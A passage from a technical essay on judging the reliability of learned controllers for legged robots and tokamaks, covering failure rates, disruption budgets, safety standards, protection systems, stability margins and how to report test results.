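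The best evidence of long operation comes from industry. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the earlier controller of the company's four-legged robot Spot had a mean time between falls of hundreds of hours. That controller, which was not learned, compared dozens of predicted motions and chose the best. The company then added a learned policy to it and reports that Spot is now less likely to fall, but gives no figure for the new controller.

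The company's test robots run for more than 2,000 hours a week, which certainly provides enough data to test whether a new policy reduces falls. If the old mean time between falls was 300 hours and the new policy doubled it, about 6,300 hours of testing would have roughly an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence. The fleet would take just over three weeks to run those hours, while a single robot running day and night would take almost nine months.

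Operators also care about interruptions other than falls. *Habilis-β* (2026) tests robots that handle objects, typically in hour-long runs, and counts every time a person has to step in because the robot exceeded a time limit or the operator stopped it. This count includes robots that get stuck without falling. A finishing time doesn't show whether a robot fell. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) describes a humanoid that finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, averaging about 25 km/h, even though it hit a barricade, fell, and waited for its handlers to set it upright.

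### When failures are less forgiving

The consequences of a fall depend on the robot and where it falls. In *ROOF* (2026), a Unitree G1 stood up in every attempt on clear, flat ground, but in only 95 of 150 attempts beneath obstacles such as boards, ladders and a table. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, reports repeated tests of approaching and opening a door but none of walking through it, because the walking was unreliable and a fall could have damaged the robot beyond repair. Its published success rate therefore leaves out the riskiest part of the task.

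Engineers can also make falls less harmful without making them rarer. *SafeFall* (2025) adds a second controller that takes over when a fall is coming, braces with the elbows and turns the hands away from the ground. With a walking controller it had not trained on, it cut peak forces on the joints and at contact points by about half. A fall count would not show this benefit, so testers also need to measure impact forces.

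The robot results are more useful as an example of how to keep records than as a source of failure rates for a machine on which every failure is expensive, such as a large tokamak. Fu and colleagues' categories could apply to a plasma discharge: the controller kept the plasma within its limits, exceeded them and recovered, or had to hand over to a protection system. The rule for time also applies to plasma control if the risk of a disruption is roughly constant.

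Industrial safety standards require far more reliability than trials can demonstrate. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid lost its communication link 12 times and came to a balanced stop each time, a result consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. The paper compares the humanoid with a reference system whose monitored power switches have about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take about two billion hours without a failure, so engineers have to calculate such rates from the reliability of components. That calculation can't be completed for the humanoid because it has no equivalent switch, and the paper gives no overall hourly failure rate for it.

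## Which metric should decide whether a controller runs on a real machine?

The choice depends mainly on what a failure costs. In the running example, controller A earns more than controller B when neither fails, but A fails more often. B becomes the better choice once each failure costs more, on top of the return lost in the failed episode, than

break-even cost = (A's mean return − B's mean return) / (A's failure rate − B's failure rate)

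This equals the penalty at which B overtook A earlier. At the training mass, it is about 65,800 units of return, as much as A earns in 66 successful episodes.

| Perturbation | Break-even cost | In successful episodes of A | Break-even downtime, in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65,800 | 66 | 70 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 350 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The last column applies when a failure causes downtime rather than a financial loss. An operator who wants the most return per hour should then compare mean return / (1 + failure rate × downtime), which gives slightly higher thresholds.

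With the same test data, the better controller depends on how much is lost when the robot falls. If someone can set the robot upright in a quarter of an episode, A is better at all three masses. If a fall breaks a gearbox and stops work for 20 episodes, A is better only at the training mass. If a fall destroys a prototype worth 1,000 episodes, B is better at all three masses.

With a penalty for each failure, the tester still has to count failures. If the penalty is 100,000 and the tester knows both failure rates exactly, B leads 930 to 899 at the training mass. But after 3,000 episodes of B without a failure, the tester knows only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, and at that rate B would score 839.

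Maris, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a similar calculation for electricity in *The impact of disruptions on the economics of a tokamak power plant*. Their model combines recovery times and other disruption costs into the average cost of a plant's power over its life, and they used it to set upper limits on the disruption rate for two types of plant. According to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026), they found that even moderate disruption rates raise the cost enough to threaten commercial viability.

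If a failure would destroy the only machine, the loss includes everything the machine would have earned afterwards, so B is clearly the better controller. But B still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 episodes at the training mass, which may be too high. The operator needs a separate limit on the risk of failure to decide whether either controller should run.

### Which metric fits which harm

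Mean return is the right metric when the only loss from a failure is output, as when a robot falls on a soft mat and gets up again. The tester should include the recovery time, because a mean per episode leaves it out.

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of episodes, suits wear that grows with the severity of an episode, such as a gearbox losing a little life in every rough landing. The score has to measure that wear, so CVaR of landing force would be more useful than CVaR of a return that mostly rewards speed. Once failures are more common than the chosen fraction, CVaR stops responding to further increases in the failure rate.

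Some operators can tolerate only a fixed number of failures. Suppose a team plans 1,000 episodes and has two spare gearboxes, and each failure uses one. At the training mass, A has about an 8% chance of failing more than twice. At 20% perturbation, that chance is over 99% for A and about 1.4% for B. The team can make this decision using only the failure rate and its upper confidence bound, without putting a price on a gearbox.

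For engineering limits, the right measure depends on how the part fails. The largest violation matters most for a bracket, which breaks at its peak force, while time above the limit matters more for a coil, which overheats when the current stays high. Violations can also do harm without ending an episode. On EXL-50U, the ENN tokamak, diverted plasmas under the existing PID controller commonly keep oscillating vertically by about 5 cm. Xing and colleagues note that this changes the gap between the plasma and a heating antenna and makes the heating less effective.

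An adversarial worst case is most useful where the damage would be irreversible. It works better for ruling out controllers than for ranking them. If the search finds a plausible condition in which the controller destroys the machine, the operator has a reason not to run it, whatever its average return. A search that finds no such condition is much weaker evidence that the controller is safe to run.

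### How many disruptions can a tokamak afford?

A tokamak's tolerance for disruptions depends on its purpose. *Prospects for Disruption Handling in a Commercial Tokamak Fusion Reactor* (Eidietis, 2021) distinguishes three cases. A present-day research tokamak can accept both disruptions and early "soft" shutdowns, in which the control system ramps the plasma down. ITER can accept only soft shutdowns. A commercial reactor can accept neither, unless it stores enough heat to keep generating power while the plasma restarts.

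Even for burning plasmas, the acceptable limit on disruptions depends on the goal. Boozer (2025) points out in *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* that a ten-second pulse could demonstrate ignition even if it ended in a disruption, as long as the machine avoided extreme damage. A power plant would have to avoid disruptions so violent or frequent that its internal parts needed regular replacement.

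The most specific limits are for ITER. *Progress in Disruption Prevention for ITER* (Strait, Barr and colleagues) describes a scenario in which at most 1% of discharges disrupt by the time the machine reaches full fusion power. A mitigation system would have to soften 95 to 99% of those disruptions, for example by injecting material that radiates the plasma's heat more evenly over the wall. As the current rises towards the planned 15 million amperes, the tolerance for unmitigated disruptions falls to about one in 10,000 discharges. Above 8.4 million amperes, some unmitigated disruptions could be so severe that the machine could tolerate only one or two in its lifetime.

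*Plasma disruption management in ITER* (Lehnen, 2016) sets a disruption mitigation target of around 95% for the thermal quench, when the plasma loses its heat, and 99% for the current quench, when its current decays.

Lehnen describes how ITER's planners use a "disruption budget" rather than a plain count of disruptions. Each disruption uses up part of an allowance that depends on metal fatigue, mechanical loads, wall erosion and the achievable mitigation rate. This resembles a violation count weighted by size. Suppose, for illustration, that a component can survive 1,000 mitigated disruptions or two unmitigated ones, and that 100 disruptions occur. With 99% mitigation, the 99 mitigated disruptions use 9.9% of the component's life and the unmitigated one uses 50%, for a total of about 60%. With 95% mitigation, the total is about 260%, although the number of disruptions is the same.

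These limits are planning figures, and the final budget is not yet settled. *Required R&D in existing fusion facilities to support the new baseline ITER* (Loarte, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) lists measurements that would help determine it, covering heat, forces and runaway electrons (electrons that a disruption accelerates to nearly the speed of light).

Power-plant designers give very different numbers for disruptions because they count different events. *ARC disruption physics and strategy* describes ARC, a tokamak power plant that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is designing to withstand one mitigated disruption a day and restart without interrupting the power output. The conference abstract of the same title gives a restart time of 20 seconds, so one such disruption a day would take up only about 0.02% of the plasma time. Both describe the target for unmitigated disruptions only as "rare".

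A limit of one disruption a day could be nearly as strict as ITER's 1% of pulses. Boozer argues that the pulses of a tokamak power plant can last only tens of minutes. If they last 20 minutes, up to 72 fit into a day, and one disruption a day is about 1.4% of pulses.

Humphreys (2011), in *High-Reliability Operation and Disruption Control in Tokamaks*, estimates that an attractive power plant must have fewer than 0.001 key component failures a year that cause an unplanned loss of availability. A disruption followed by a restart in 20 seconds would not count towards this limit, but one that damaged the wall might.

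### What a test programme can show

Functional safety engineers also set limits that are hard to check by testing. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels for functions that protect people or equipment, such as an emergency stop. For functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, each level has a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table compares these limits with the tokamak figures and shows how much failure-free testing would establish each one at 95% confidence:

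| Limit | Maximum rate | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|---|
| ITER, all disruptions at full power | 1% of discharges | 299 discharges |
| ITER, unmitigated disruptions | about 1 in 10,000 discharges | 29,956 discharges |
| ARC, mitigated disruptions | 1 per day | 3 days |
| Power plant, key component failures | 0.001 per year | 3,000 years |
| IEC 61508, level 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 34 years |
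| IEC 61508, level 2 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 340 years |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3,400 years |
| IEC 61508, level 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 34,000 years |

The times assume a constant failure rate and nonstop operation. A fleet that logs 2,000 robot-hours a week, as Boston Dynamics' test fleet does, could reach the level 1 figure in just under three years and the level 2 figure in almost 29 years.

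The published hardware tests of learned plasma controllers used little more than ten discharges each, far too few to show that a controller meets any of these limits. A longer but still realistic test could show that a controller meets ARC's daily limit, and a long campaign could do the same for ITER's 1% limit, but testing the controller alone will not be enough for the other limits.

Besides a low failure rate, IEC 61508 has requirements for how engineers specify, design and check a safety function, because testing cannot reveal every design error. This is one reason to leave the learned controller outside the safety function and use a simpler, independent system for that function.

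### When a protection system stands behind the controller

An independent protection system watches the machine and intervenes when the controller is about to lose it. It might cut a robot's motor power or trigger mitigation on a tokamak. The rate of serious failures is then a product:

unprotected failures = controller failure rate × share of those failures that the protection system misses

If a controller disrupts 1% of discharges and the protection system misses 1% of disruptions, one discharge in 10,000 ends in an unmitigated disruption, which matches ITER's figure. Engineers can test the two rates separately. Showing each with 97.5% confidence, and so both with at least 95%, takes 368 discharges without a disruption and 368 successful mitigations. That is 736 tests, instead of the 29,956 needed to test the combined rate directly.

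The saving depends on two conditions. First, the team has to provoke disruptions deliberately, because at a rate of 1% it would wait almost 37,000 discharges for 368 natural ones. This is safer on smaller tokamaks, and Loarte and colleagues ask for mitigation tests on machines of different sizes so that researchers can extrapolate to ITER. Second, the protection system has to work as well in disruptions that the controller causes as in deliberate ones. If a faulty sensor causes 1% of the disruptions and also prevents the protection system from detecting them, the share of missed disruptions rises from 1% to about 2%, so the rate of unmitigated disruptions roughly doubles.

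Protection also changes which controller is worth running. If an unprotected failure in the running example costs 100,000 units, B is the better choice at all three masses. A protection system that catches 99% of failures, at a cost of 500 units per intervention, lowers the average cost per failure to 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about 1,500 units. A is then the better choice at the training mass and at 20% perturbation. If the system catches only 90% of failures, the average cost is about 10,500 units, and A is better only at the training mass.

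Interventions still have drawbacks. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) notes that even a mitigated disruption reduces operating time, and Lehnen's budget includes mitigated events. Eidietis adds that both false shutdowns and missed disruptions damage a commercial reactor's mission. False alarms can outnumber real ones. If 1% of 10,000 discharges are heading for a disruption, a detector that catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others will trigger 99 necessary interventions and 198 unnecessary ones.

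A tester has to report both how often the protection system intervened and how often it failed to intervene when necessary. The sum of the two is an upper limit on the controller's own failures, because the controller might have recovered by itself in some of the cases where the system intervened.

Separating interventions by type also helps, because a controller whose interventions are mostly small corrections is safer than one that regularly needs emergency mitigation, even if both have the same intervention rate. Strait and colleagues distinguish a trigger for emergency mitigation, which may need as little as 30 milliseconds of warning, from an earlier warning that identifies the problem and leaves time to correct it. According to Eidietis, a "rapid" soft shutdown on ITER takes about 60 seconds and is difficult when the coils are near their limits.

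### Why a sampled curve is not a guarantee

A robustness curve covers only the perturbation values, disturbances and simulator that the tester used, and the line between two points is a guess. GS and colleagues use a grid of sensor and action noise to define an "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which they accept a controller. Their confidence bounds apply at the grid settings, so treating the conditions between those settings as safe is an extra assumption.

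Classical control theory can cover a whole set of systems without sampling, provided that it has a model. Take a plasma whose vertical displacement z grows at a rate γ, with a coil that pushes it back in proportion to its displacement:

dz/dt = γz − kz

The displacement shrinks whenever k is greater than the growth rate γ. If an engineer sets k to three times the expected growth rate, the loop is stable for every constant growth rate below k, including untested ones. Equivalently, if the growth rate is as expected, the loop stays stable with feedback at just over a third of its intended strength, a tolerance called the gain margin.

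A phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, which engineers can convert into a time delay. If the displacement doubles every 1.5 ms, as in the MAST-U simulation by Li and colleagues, this loop is stable for every constant delay below 0.94 ms. A sweep that tested delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 ms would show that the loop is stable at the first two and unstable at the third, but not where between 0.5 and 1 ms it becomes unstable.

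Separate margins can miss the effect of combined changes, however. The loop is stable with a delay of 0.8 ms, or with feedback one third stronger than intended and no delay, but it is unstable with both changes because the stronger feedback lowers the delay limit to 0.74 ms. Engineers can account for such combinations by calculating a worst-case gain bound, an upper limit on how much any system in a stated set can amplify a disturbance. The set can include systems in which several properties change at once.

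These guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. Real coils have a maximum voltage, which the equation above omits. Suppose the strongest available push can just hold the plasma 20 mm off centre at the expected growth rate. If the growth rate doubles, the loop is still stable according to the gain margin, but the coil can no longer recover a plasma more than 10 mm off centre. A sweep in a simulator with realistic voltage limits would show this loss. Ordinary margins are also valid only if the system's properties stay constant during the episode.

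A learned controller adds another difficulty because a neural network's response is usually nonlinear. An engineer can approximate it with a linear rule near one operating point and calculate margins there, but those margins are of little use for predicting the response to large displacements. Xing and colleagues list classical robust designs on the TCV, DIII-D and Russian Globus-M/M2 tokamaks. For their own learned controller, they added a term that corrects persistent errors caused by differences between the model and the machine. Those differences would also affect a margin calculated from the same model.

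Margins and sweeps work best as checks on each other, because a margin can rule out instability between the tested points, and a sweep can include the limits and nonlinear effects that the margin leaves out. Neither covers a fault that is missing from both models.

### What to print beside the curve

A tester can give readers most of what they need in a short table for each point of the sweep. This one describes a hypothetical test of A and B at 20% perturbation:

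| Item | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | Fall before the time limit | Fall before the time limit |
| Training seeds | 5 trained, 1 chosen before this test | 5 trained, 1 chosen before this test |
| Episodes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mean return | 991 | 940 |
| CVaR at 5%, over episodes | 820 | 932 |
| Failures | 20 (1.0%) | 1 (0.05%) |
| Upper bound on failure rate, 95% confidence | 1.45% | 0.24% |
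| Episodes with torso over 1 cm too low | 6% | 0.5% |
| Episodes with torso over 10 cm too low | 1% | 0.05% |

An operator can use these numbers to calculate the break-even cost or to compare the failure rate with a limit. If the limit is 1%, B passes and A does not. The bounds apply to one point, so a tester who checks several points needs the correction for multiple tests. If the test includes a protection system, the table also needs the number of interventions of each type, the false alarms and the missed failures.

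The seed row matters because the 2,000 episodes describe only the chosen controller. A paper that compares training algorithms should give the same figures for each of the five controllers, or at least for the best and the worst.

The main objection is that all this takes too much machine time, but that hardly applies in simulation, where every row comes from the same episodes and the tester only has to save the outcomes. On hardware, a tight upper bound takes many runs, but a loose one needs no extra runs. A team with ten clean discharges can report "0 of 10, upper bound 26%" and print the simulated results separately.

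The objection is stronger when good reporting requires different experiments. Running a learned controller for a complete discharge exposes the machine to more risk than running it for 100 ms. The added risk may be acceptable on EXL-50U, because 38% of recent discharges disrupted anyway, but it would not be on ITER at full current.

On a tokamak, operators can collect the evidence in stages. Strait and colleagues expect early operation at reduced current and energy to tolerate more disruptions. Lehnen recommends tracking how much of the disruption budget has been used, so that operators can change their plans if they are using it too quickly. A team could keep a similar record for a new controller, starting at low current and increasing it only when the upper bound meets the limit for that stage. Success at low current doesn't prove safety at higher current, where the plasma behaves differently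 and a disruption does more damage, so each increase would also need support from models and from tests of the protection system.
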